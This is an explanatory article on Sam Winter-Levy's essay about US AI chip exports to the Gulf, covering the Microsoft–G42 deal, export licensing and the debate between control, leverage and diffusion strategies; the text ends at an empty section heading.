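# Sam Winter-Levy's "The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy": AI chips as a tool of US foreign policy

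## The essay and its setting

In autumn 2024 the American journal *Foreign Affairs* published Sam Winter-Levy's *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy*, an essay about a bargain then taking shape between the United States and two Gulf monarchies, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both states wanted AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. American firms design the best of these chips, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have them. Some officials in Washington thought the Gulf states might loosen their ties to China in exchange for access. According to the Middle East Institute, President Donald Trump agreed to sell advanced chips to both countries during a trip to the region the following year.

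Winter-Levy studied war before he worked on AI. He works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. The Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Sam Winter-Levy*, lists a first degree in English literature from Oxford and a doctorate in politics from Princeton on the strategic costs and benefits of proxy warfare. A state that fights by proxy arms a partner whose aims only partly match its own, and selling strategic technology to Gulf monarchies raises a similar problem. According to *Sam Winter-Levy*, a page from the technology policy think tank ITIF, he reported for *The Economist* before joining Carnegie and was a staff editor at *Foreign Affairs*, which published the essay.

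Winter-Levy has continued to write on the subject, and he is a party to the dispute that the essay describes. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy 2025) warned the United States, which had freed itself from dependence on the region's oil, against coming to depend on the region for AI. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy 2026), written with a co-author, discussed the many countries that US-Chinese competition could leave behind. In March 2026 the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, published his recommendations for the US government's AI exports programme.

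### A summit in Riyadh

The essay opens at the Global AI Summit in Riyadh in September 2024, next door to the Ritz-Carlton, where Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had imprisoned hundreds of wealthy Saudis on corruption charges in 2017. Dancers wave fluorescent bars under chandeliers while green code in the style of *The Matrix* runs down a screen behind them. A narrator announces "a sublime and transcendent entity", meaning artificial intelligence, and a digital avatar named Artificial Superintelligence One sings John Lennon's "Imagine" with a young boy. Robots pour tea, and attendants hand out stickers that read "Data is the new oil".

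Other accounts of the summit confirm its scale and some of the strangeness in Winter-Levy's dry description. Traffic Technology Today, a trade publication, also reported a performance set to "Imagine", but at the opening ceremony, whereas the one Winter-Levy describes was on the morning of the last day. The Saudi government's data and AI authority hosted the summit. According to Ameen's *About The Riyadh AI Summit*, the crown prince was its patron and the programme had more than 300 speakers. Blogging from the summit in *A disruption in the international AI landscape*, Wood (2024) took seriously the possibility that Saudi Arabia would join the small group of countries with the most influence over AI, and upset the existing order by doing so.

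In the scene Winter-Levy describes, American and Chinese technology companies were pitching their products at the same event, and both were announcing memorandums of understanding with the Saudi government. Analysts call a country in this position a swing state because Washington and Beijing both court it and it commits to neither.

### What each party wanted

Winter-Levy writes that the rulers of Saudi Arabia and the UAE see AI as a way to use their oil wealth to build a different kind of economy before the world gives up fossil fuels. Their interest predated the chatbot boom but had grown sharply by the time he wrote. His figures are from 2024. Saudi Arabia planned a $40 billion fund to invest in AI and had set up Silicon Valley-style start-up accelerators to attract programmers to Riyadh. In 2019, the UAE had opened what he describes as the world's first university dedicated to AI, and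 by the government's count the number of AI workers in the country had quadrupled since 2021. The UAE had also released open-source language models that it claimed matched those of Google and Meta, and launched an investment firm for AI and semiconductors that could eventually manage more than $100 billion.

Much of this describes plans or relies on the governments' own figures. Winter-Levy was able to look more closely in late 2024, when he visited the UAE with a group of American scholars. The trip led to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (Allen, Adamson and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that he wrote with three others. They interviewed top officials and executives in private and came away convinced that the commitment was real. The Emirati embassy had suggested and helped to arrange some of the interviews. Government strategists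 told them that AI should supply 20 percent of the UAE's non-oil economy by 2031. The investment firm in the essay is presumably MGX, which an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, a state AI council and the AI company G42 had announced in March 2024 with an expected $100 billion in assets. The UAE does not publish its total spending on AI, but the report puts it somewhere between many tens and the low hundreds of billions of dollars. It expected Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. Gulf money on this scale could make a real difference to individual American projects, but it could not replace what the American companies were already spending.

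Those companies wanted capital and energy, and Winter-Levy calls the two states and their sovereign wealth funds "tantalizing partners". The energy may have been the stronger attraction. The CSIS report cites a US Department of Energy estimate that data centres could use between 6.7 and 12 percent of American electricity by 2028. New power supply was slow to build in the United States, while the UAE had plenty of energy and built fast. Microsoft and other large cloud and AI firms told the visiting scholars that nearly all of them would find the UAE at least as attractive a place to build as the United States if export approvals kept coming quickly.

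The third party in the essay is a group of policymakers in Washington, "some" in Winter-Levy's wording, who saw a rare opportunity to use the promise of American computing power to draw the two states away from China and deepen a coalition against Iran. These aims are separate, since a Gulf government might gladly cooperate against Iran, its rival, and still see no reason to give up its largest customer. China was the UAE's top trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 by Emirati estimates, and in July 2024 the two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang, according to CSIS. One senior Emirati strategist told the scholars that complete decoupling from China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers. US officials could hope for a narrower break, in AI and perhaps a few neighbouring technologies. In August 2024, DGA Group's *AI Diplomacy Emerges as a Key Factor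 in Gulf Foreign Policy* described the UAE as already committed to such a turn, which it called "significant – if precarious".

### AI chips, compute and the export licence

The Gulf states had money, land and power. They did not have the chips, and everything in the bargain depends on that shortage.

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU, which does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the design also suits neural networks, which are trained by repeatedly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running the finished model to answer a question, called inference, also requires chips, though often fewer or less advanced ones for any single task.

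The practical concern is compute, the total computing power of the chips in a data centre. In November 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly raised $6 billion to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $60,000 apiece if the whole sum went on them. China could not offer a comparable supply. CSIS reported that Chinese AI models were catching up with American ones by late 2024, but that Chinese factories still lagged badly in chip quality and even more in volume. Emirati officials repeatedly told the visiting scholars that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to break with China in AI.

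US export law applies to advanced AI chips even after they leave the country, and even though a factory in Taiwan makes most of the best ones. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover goods of American origin anywhere in the world. They also cover certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment, including advanced AI chips. A company in Dubai that lawfully buys a controlled processor also needs American permission to resell it to a buyer in China.

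An export licence is that permission. The seller applies to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and officials there and at other agencies refuse the application, grant it, or grant it with conditions. The outcome depends heavily on what they presume at the start. In *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, a paper for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, Dent and Rumley (2024) set out export policies ranging from permissive to restrictive. Under one of the more permissive policies, every advanced chip would need a licence, but officials would presume approval once the buying country had given certain assurances. Dent and Rumley expected many in the Gulf to welcome that arrangement, but warned that assurances would not remove the underlying risk to American technology.

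The conditions attached to a licence make it an instrument of policy. G42, the state-linked Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans, showed the CSIS visitors a list of the requirements that came with its American licences. It had to keep restricted companies out, submit to inspections, monitor its computer security, keep records and report any breach of the terms to the US government. Most of these requirements are meant to prevent diversion, in which controlled chips end up with a user or in a country that the licence did not allow. Smuggling is the older form of diversion, and inspectors can check for it by counting the machines. Remote access is harder to police because a customer in another country can rent the chips' computing power over the internet without the chips being moved.

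The United States first put controls of this kind on AI chips in 2022, targeting China. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to parts of the Middle East, fearing that Chinese firms would get access to the chips there, as Interconnected's *Swing Vote of Global AI Competition* explained. That October, Soliman (2023) wrote in *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf* that the latest rules appeared to deny licences for Nvidia and AMD chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. This overstated the restriction, since by late 2024 the US government had reportedly approved H100 shipments to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. Still, Gulf buyers of top-end chips, who had previously needed only money and a place in Nvidia's queue, now also needed US government approval, which gave US officials something to trade.

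Some Emiratis also resented how the US Commerce Department classifies their country. It places the UAE in group D:4, together with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. One official complained to the CSIS visitors about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors", and pointed to the UAE's record of working with the United States on space and civil nuclear power. Others had not been told exactly what the UAE would have to do to move to a better group, and wanted to know.

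US officials had not settled the matter among themselves either. In October 2024, news reports suggested that the Commerce Department might further restrict chip exports to the UAE and other countries, possibly by capping how many each could buy. *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributed the reports to a "deep ambivalence" within the Biden administration about exporting AI technology, and about Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in particular. Nearly everyone involved wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about whether putting chips in Abu Dhabi would help.

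### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy sorted out that disagreement in a longer Carnegie paper in December, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024). He drew on dozens of interviews over three months with companies, academics and policymakers across the American political spectrum, and with officials and analysts in places including Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. He found three positions. A strategy of control would keep the most advanced AI technology within a small group of close US allies that excludes Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It appeals most to national security officials and to people who expect AI to become dramatically more powerful within a few years. A strategy of diffusion would spread American AI abroad quickly and with few limits, so that other countries build on it before a Chinese alternative arrives. It appeals mainly to business and to people who expect slower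 change. A strategy of leverage falls between the two and would grant access country by country in return for concessions. Winter-Levy calls these groupings "crude" and "stylized", and concedes that a person can hold one view about chips and another about software. They still separate the disagreements better than the usual labels of hawk and dove, because a hawk on China can end up in any of the three camps. In his view, the Biden administration had drifted towards leverage. Leverage is discussed first below, because US officials had already tried it on G42, followed by the two policies on either side of it.

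## Trading chips for concessions, and the Microsoft–G42 deal

Using chips as leverage depends on the buyer having no other supplier. In late 2024, as Winter-Levy explained in the Carnegie paper, a Gulf state that Washington turned down could not simply order from China, which did not make enough advanced chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export them. An American export licence was therefore very valuable to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and Washington gave up little by issuing one as long as nobody diverted the chips. This allowed Washington to ask for policy concessions in return for a licence.

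The other two strategies arguably waste this advantage. If Washington reserves the chips for close allies, it gets no concessions from anyone else, and if it lets companies sell freely, it has nothing left to bargain with. Washington also keeps its leverage for a while after a sale. Dent and Rumley point out that data centres must replace or upgrade their chips every few years, so a buyer who breaks a promise will soon need another licence. Chinese production is growing, though, which supporters of leverage see as a reason to bargain early.

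### What to ask for

Supporters disagree about which concessions to ask for. Lennart Heim, an analyst at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, would ask only for AI safety and security measures. A buyer might have to protect model weights from theft, check who is renting its data centres, report AI incidents, and keep a register of chips so that inspectors can tell whether any have moved. It might also have to set up a national AI safety institute. Heim and O'Keefe are mainly concerned with the very large computing clusters behind the most advanced models, and would generally exempt smaller clusters. O'Keefe wants rules "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI".

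The broad version has no such limit. Winter-Levy's examples include dropping Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, stopping joint military exercises with China, giving US forces bases or overflight rights, backing American positions at the UN, and ending support for armed proxies in civil wars. Dent and Rumley favour a middle position. They suggest a buyer could set up a body to screen Chinese investment in sensitive sectors, or limit its sovereign wealth funds' ties to China.

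The narrow version is easier to defend because the conditions protect what is being sold. A thief who copies model weights in Abu Dhabi harms the American company that trained the model, whatever the UAE's foreign policy. The broad version could achieve more, but every demand draws on the same bargaining power. If the United States asks for a Huawei ban, an air base and a UN vote in return for one licence, it may get none of them. In the G42 case, US officials asked for AI security and a break with Chinese suppliers, and mostly left the rest of Emirati foreign policy alone.

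### G42's break with China

G42, founded in 2018, had close ties to the UAE's government. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, noted that its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. He is also the president's brother. The company held a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's parent, worked with the Chinese genetics firm BGI Genomics, and ran Huawei equipment in its data centres. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had earlier signed a deal with Huawei while working at a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that critics accused of serious privacy breaches. According to Dent and Rumley, G42 was reportedly a top White House priority in dealings with the UAE throughout 2023.

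American officials could threaten G42 as well as reward it. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, its register of organisations that face the strictest export restrictions. The threat was awkward to carry out, because listing a company run by the Emirati president's brother could have damaged the whole US-UAE relationship, but it was probably still useful.

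By then G42 had already begun to reduce its ties to China. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence there. A G42 representative told Allen and colleagues that the company had sold its passive stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology firms, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. The next month Xiao told the *Financial Times*, "We cannot work with both sides." In February 2024 G42's investment arm announced that it had exited all its Chinese investments.

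G42 also removed Chinese hardware from its data centres. It valued the hardware at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched the removal of Huawei machines. One G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost a good deal of its value, so the loss was smaller than the figure suggests. China has retaliated against other countries for similar steps, but it made no public complaint this time. Allen and colleagues wondered whether the two governments had reached a quiet agreement.

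The sale of the Chinese holdings looks weaker still. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that they had gone to Lunate, a newer Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. Allen and colleagues call this "more of a reorganization than true divestment". The transfer helped somewhat if the United States wanted to separate the company handling American chips from Chinese partners, but it achieved nothing if the aim was to stop Emirati money from funding Chinese technology.

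### Microsoft's investment and the security terms

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The *New York Times* reported that the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal, according to GZERO Media. That June Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a "positive development" because Microsoft would replace Huawei. G42 executives later told Allen and colleagues that they had sought a partnership rather than capital. Microsoft's leaders decided to invest after seeing G42's plans for a large data centre in Kenya.

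An Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement sets out the security terms. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, though the US and UAE governments advised on the text. Microsoft has since said that it covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible use of AI, and checks on customers. Press reports add that G42 may not use Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armed forces. They also say that contractors who work for the US Defense Department audit the data centres, and that Chinese nationals may not enter them.

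G42 told the CSIS visitors that it had also adopted more than 100 controls from a US government security standard, and that it took particular care in examining customers who train advanced models. Allen and colleagues found nothing to contradict this account, but they judged many of the measures to be normal practice at commercial data centres and could not tell whether they would stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

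### Objections in Congress

In the first of the partnership's two phases, Microsoft restricted transfers of sensitive technology. The second would involve export-controlled chips and model weights, The Japan Times (2024) reported. On 10 July 2024, two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to intervene before the second phase began. In their letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), they requested an intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese state and wanted to see the results before any technology was transferred. They alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had ties to Chinese-linked entities that were working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They also noted that the UAE's president had just visited Beijing, where he reportedly discussed AI cooperation.

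McCaul and Moolenaar wanted "significantly more robust" safeguards in the deal's second phase and a say for Congress in setting them, but they did not ask Sullivan to cancel the deal. They complained that the administration was moving ahead without consulting Congress, though they described their conversations with Microsoft as productive. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties in both houses while drafting the assurance agreement and changed the text in response.

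Days after the letter, a delegation from Moolenaar's committee travelled to the Gulf, but its meetings in the UAE were cancelled at the last moment at the request of the Emirati ambassador to Washington. Politico reported that Microsoft planned to share less sensitive technology with G42 than it had intended. In September the UAE's president visited the White House, and the two governments issued a joint statement on AI cooperation. Dent and Rumley think the visit settled most of the administration's worries. That month Semafor reported that G42 had begun to receive advanced Nvidia chips.

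### What each side got

By the end of 2024 G42 had given up its Huawei machines, its direct Chinese holdings and some of its freedom to choose customers. In return it had received $1.5 billion, a large American customer for its data centres and a route to American chips. Microsoft had bought a stake in G42, a board seat and a regional base for Azure, and its executives hoped that G42 would help it reach African and Asian markets before Chinese competitors did. Without spending any money, the US government had got Huawei out of the data centres of one important company.

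The UAE itself had conceded much less. The state-owned telecoms company e& kept working with both Huawei and Microsoft, and in February 2024 it signed a new memorandum with Huawei on making its networks, including data centres, more energy-efficient. As of 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 company that is building Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE.

Khazna was building three data centres for Microsoft with room for nearly 100,000 H100s, but Biden-era licences allowed Microsoft to accumulate computing power equal to only 21,500 A100s, an older and weaker Nvidia chip. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved shipments of Nvidia's far more powerful GB300s, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* described this as nearly tripling Microsoft's compute in the country, though Microsoft's figures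 come closer to quadrupling it. In November Microsoft announced that it would ship the chips, despite a statement by Trump that they would not be exported, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

Microsoft expects to have spent $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029, ten times its original investment in G42. The war with Iran raised doubts about the Gulf as a place for expensive data centres, but in September 2026 Microsoft still planned to spend at least $10 billion across the region by 2030 on data centres and backup cables (Warner, 2026, *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*). It also announced a technology framework covering the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar (Combs, 2026, *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*).

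### Misjudgement, delay and offence

Winter-Levy thinks such deals are hard to get right, first because negotiators can misjudge their own strength. Washington could ask for too little and give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, or ask for too much and lose the sale, offend a partner and leave the market to China.

The G42 deal looks reasonable given what the United States first gave in return. G42 cut its main Chinese ties before it received the chips, and the US government then licensed a limited number for a site that Microsoft ran. The same concessions would be too little in exchange for the much larger sales that followed. In May 2025 the UAE secured a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.

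Washington could also overestimate its leverage. The Emiratis' willingness to break with China in AI depended on America's technological lead, so a smaller lead would weaken the bargain. One Microsoft executive argued that the lead would matter less over time, because customers who have built on American systems find it hard to leave. Allen and colleagues doubted that this would be true of a company as rich as G42, which aims to run its services on several makers' chips so that customers need not care which they use. For now, that gives G42 little independence from Washington, since two of the alternative suppliers it has turned to, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are also subject to US export controls.

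The second difficulty is delay, which does damage even when the bargain succeeds. Microsoft repeatedly complained about slow licensing, and one of its senior representatives said Huawei was exploiting the wait "to the extreme". Huawei was a top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing cited the delays as proof of American arrogance. Uncertainty about US requirements added to the problem. One Emirati official said the government hesitated to cut further ties with China until Washington explained how to earn a better export classification.

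The third problem is that giving each country a quota of chips would cause offense, because it would publicly rank countries by how much Washington trusts them. One industry source called this ranking a "trustometer". Emiratis already resented sharing an export category with Yemen, and a month after Winter-Levy's paper, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted the whole world into tiers.

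Clear published standards would reduce both delay and offence. Dent and Rumley recommended them. A G42 executive complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less careful competitors, and wanted the same requirements for companies everywhere. But the strategy was meant to get extra concessions from particular countries, and the more uniform the terms are, the less room American negotiators have to ask for them.

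### Making the promises enforceable

By late 2025 the debate had shifted to the terms of the big Gulf sales, and some writers wanted more concessions in return for the chips. In September, Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposed that Saudi Arabia and the UAE should limit their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies in return for continued access. That would cover the Lunate problem, and also deals such as the Chinese start-up Zhipu's $400 million funding round in 2024, which included the venture arm of the Saudi state oil company, Aramco. The article also proposed that Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones. TAMM, a government services platform in the UAE, still ran on Tencent's cloud. These demands are more practical than a general request to move away from China, because they are specific and officials could check most of them.

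In *Compute Is the New Oil* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2025), Benaim was more cautious about what to demand. He supported the Gulf deals on balance but objected that the Trump administration had announced them before settling the terms, which left it in a weak position to ask for more. He would keep American technology away from Huawei's hardware and staff, and would restrict cooperation with China only where it could erode US military advantages. He also wanted Gulf data centres to watch for suspicious remote access and report it as promptly as American ones do, because a sanctioned customer can rent computing power through a front company. He would expand the Commerce Department bureau that oversees chip exports and bring in US intelligence agencies to check compliance.

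Benaim relies on buyers' need to replace their chips to enforce the terms. If a buyer breaks them, Washington can withhold the next shipment, though only as a last resort. Kody McKinley, a US Army veteran writing in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), proposed a faster and less drastic penalty. Contracts would include automatic "snapbacks" that cut a buyer's computing quota if a banned supplier or person gained access to the system. The buyer would get its quota back once inspectors had confirmed a fix. Chips would report their location and some information about their use, and American auditors could read the records of who had accessed model weights.

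A smaller penalty is more credible because Washington could impose it without wrecking an alliance. McKinley's plan would also need a lot of monitoring equipment and a host government willing to accept it. Without a similar plan, the United States would have to wait for its main sanction to take effect, because the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running for years after a breach. By the time they needed replacing, Huawei might have something good enough to sell.

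## Two rival policies: keep the chips close or sell them widely

Supporters of a control strategy think no set of promises would make large chip exports to the Gulf safe, while supporters of diffusion think haggling over promises wastes time that Chinese companies will use.

### The case for control

Under a policy of control, as Winter-Levy describes it, the United States would share its most advanced AI technology with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence arrangement. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea would probably be included too, and perhaps a few more rich democracies. India and Türkiye would be left out, along with the Gulf states. The restrictions would cover large computing clusters and model weights as well as chips.

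Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the clearest early case for keeping the chips close in a widely read June 2024 memo, which Ivanka Trump recommended. He expected that breakthroughs in AI could come within a few years and speed up science enough to change the balance of power. In his view, building an AI system that could help design biological weapons or break into an enemy's networks would then matter more than any other national security project. He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and asked whether Americans wanted its infrastructure controlled by "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship".

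People who accept this forecast worry first about theft. A model's weights are a file, and a data centre worker can reach machines that a foreign hacker would have to break into. The host government is well placed to recruit that worker. In 2014 and 2015 Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter and stole sensitive information, and Winter-Levy thinks a similar operation would be easier on Saudi soil. He adds that Chinese spies can operate more easily in the Gulf, because its governments are far behind Western allies at catching disloyal insiders.

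A host government could also seize a data centre instead of spying on it. Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in the 1950s, and Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. No data centre is yet worth such a rupture with Washington, but one might be if the host's leaders believed that a major breakthrough was close. They would gain only a few years' use of the chips before needing American replacements, which is a strong deterrent unless they expect those years to be decisive. The danger grows when the chips are all in one place. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that G42 would own an entire cluster and rent space in it to American companies.

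Chinese firms can rent access to chips instead of stealing them. The Council on Foreign Relations column *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* reports ample evidence that they have used shell companies to reach leading American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

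Domestic repression is harder to prevent with export limits. The chips that run a chatbot can also search camera footage and intercepted messages. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accuse both Gulf governments of a "disturbing habit of spying on U.S. citizens". Even a modest shipment would be enough, since they estimate that tens of thousands of chips would support sophisticated intelligence analysis and even the modelling of nuclear weapons. They doubt that Washington could keep any country below that level, because governments can already rent clusters that large remotely.

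The last worry is about AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophes such as AI systems acting outside human control or helping terrorists build weapons. American firms control most of the world's compute, so they and American regulators have a large influence on how carefully developers proceed. Competition between the United States and China already tempts both sides to cut corners on safety. If Gulf companies could also train the most advanced models, each developer would face more competition and have less time for testing, and more parties would have to agree to any slowdown. Chips alone would not let the Gulf train such models, though, because it is short of skilled researchers.

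Critics of control reply that it only gains time, and they question how that time would be used. America's dominance in chips depends on the current state of the industry, and countries cut off from American supply have a reason to fund alternatives. Supporters accept that the lead will shrink, but if Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, even a short delay at the right moment would be very valuable.

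### What Winter-Levy would still sell

In May 2025, shortly before Trump's trip to the Gulf, Winter-Levy argued against the proposed chip sales to the region. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, which he wrote with Alasdair Phillips-Robins, then a colleague at Carnegie, compared them to Russia's sale of Alaska in 1867 for about two cents an acre. Alaska's oil has since brought the state more than $180 billion.

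The strongest argument against selling chips to the Gulf was that they were scarce. American AI companies were trying to buy every chip they could find, so each one sold to a Gulf company was one that an American company could not have. Opponents of the sales also thought that supporters exaggerated the need for Gulf energy. Faster permits would allow more building in the United States, and Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway had spare power. Even if only American companies could build in the Gulf, each would feel pressure to follow its rivals to cheap energy and capital, and the industry would gradually move abroad.

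They recommended a mixture of control and sales, writing that "a hard bargain does not mean no bargain." They would let American companies build some data centres with local partners such as G42, but keep the largest and most sophisticated operations out of the region. Emirati companies could have enough chips to train models one generation behind the best. In exchange, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors.

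Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) put numbers on this a week later in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. They judged that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep frontier development in the United States. Humain, Saudi Arabia's new state-backed company, was to buy 18,000 at first, well within that range. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on course for data centres as large as those the leading developers use. Washington was reportedly considering allowing G42 alone a million by 2027, which could be enough for the largest training cluster in the world.

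They preferred selling to several buyers rather than one, and preferred joint ventures with American companies to sole Gulf ownership. They would bar Chinese customers from using the chips remotely to train advanced models or do military work, but would allow other remote uses, because using foreign cloud services keeps Chinese companies dependent on them. They also warned against trading chips for promises of Gulf investment in the United States, because those promises often include projects already under way.

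This is a firmer position than Winter-Levy had taken in 2024. The essay opens by describing what attracted each side to a bargain, and in the Carnegie paper that December he saw merit in all three strategies. But it is not much of a reversal, because the December paper already included the risk of theft, the weakness of Chinese supply and the value of a Gulf promise to drop Chinese technology, mostly as other people's arguments. By May he was making these arguments himself, and using the ones for control to justify asking for more in return for the chips. He has since co-written papers reflecting both policies. *The Compute Coalition* is about building AI "in the Free World", and *The Other AI Race* proposes an export promotion strategy for the Global South.

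### The case for diffusion

Companies that sell AI technology tend to favor diffusion because they stand to profit from it. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have opposed controls on model weights, and chipmakers have resisted wider controls on hardware. Winter-Levy points out that the economic argument for diffusion does not depend on these companies' motives.

The case for selling widely begins with lock-in. A ministry that builds its services on an American cloud trains its staff to use it, writes software for it and stores its records there. Moving to a Chinese cloud later would mean redoing much of that work. As more local firms choose the same system, more programmers learn it and more applications run on it, which makes it more attractive to the next customer. The first supplier therefore has an advantage that a slightly better or cheaper rival may not overcome.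 *Promoting the Stack*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the related argument that a country that buys American chips in a package with models and applications is less likely to turn to China for the software.

Some supporters add a political argument. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, wrote that information technologies come with "cultural, political and philosophical values" built in. A country that adopts a Chinese model, for example, may get answers about Taiwan that reflect the Chinese government's position.

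China could win some of these customers without matching the best American chips. Chinese companies could become competitive first in local data centres for inference, which can often run on weaker chips. If American companies refuse to build in a country, its government may prefer a Chinese data centre at home to an American service hosted abroad. War on the Rocks describes a similar case in Saudi Arabia, where Huawei's cloud region in Riyadh gave buyers a ready option while American providers faced additional reviews.

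Advocates of diffusion also cite historical examples. US controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow, because foreign customers who could not buy from American companies bought from others. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution, which advocates say mainly limited the market for its own manufacturers.

Both precedents apply only if the refused customer can buy elsewhere. In 2025, Gulf buyers had no large Chinese supplier and American chipmakers had other customers waiting, so the United States lost little by refusing a Gulf sale. The precedents will become more relevant as Chinese production grows. They also fit cloud services and software better than chips, since a chip buyer can reconsider its supplier each time it replaces its chips.

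Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute, applied the case for diffusion to the Gulf in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* (2025). He argued that the region could use American technology to supply AI services to emerging markets across Asia and Africa. In his view, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had shown that they preferred the United States by working with American companies and investing in American AI infrastructure. If Washington rejected them out of suspicion, or because they are not democracies, he argued, China would take its place. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) proposed a formal AI compact between the United States and the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies. The United States would treat the members as trusted AI allies and speed up their approvals, and would get energy and capital for new data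 centres.

Soliman is right that the two sides have complementary needs, but a preference for American chips is weak evidence of loyalty when nobody else can supply comparable chips in quantity. The plan also puts expensive infrastructure within range of Iran, which struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) rejected calls to move the work elsewhere.

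### How soon AI will matter

Much of this dispute is about how AI will develop. Advocates of control often expect sudden breakthroughs that would give the first country to achieve them a large lead. If that happens, delaying a rival by a year could decide which country gets there first, which would matter far more than lost chip sales.

Advocates of diffusion more often compare AI to electricity. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Winter-Levy cites, studied general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use once they have adapted to them. They found that the effects of such technologies on national power have been "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". On that view, the country that gains most is the one whose factories, offices and armed forces put the technology to use. Doing so takes decades and many trained people, so getting the best chips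 a year late would set a rival back very little.

The forecast also affects how much the buyer will offer for the chips. Sheikh Tahnoun, the Emirati national security adviser who chairs G42, is reportedly a "true believer" that AI will soon match humans at every task, and he wants the chips for that reason. Aschenbrenner's case for withholding them rests on much the same forecast.

Some risks do not depend on when the next AI breakthrough comes. A government can spy on its critics with the AI it already has, and a Chinese firm can rent chips through a shell company. Still, Winter-Levy expected that a stark demonstration of a new AI capability would strengthen the case for control, and it is hard to see what else would persuade so many people at once.

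### The AI Diffusion Rule

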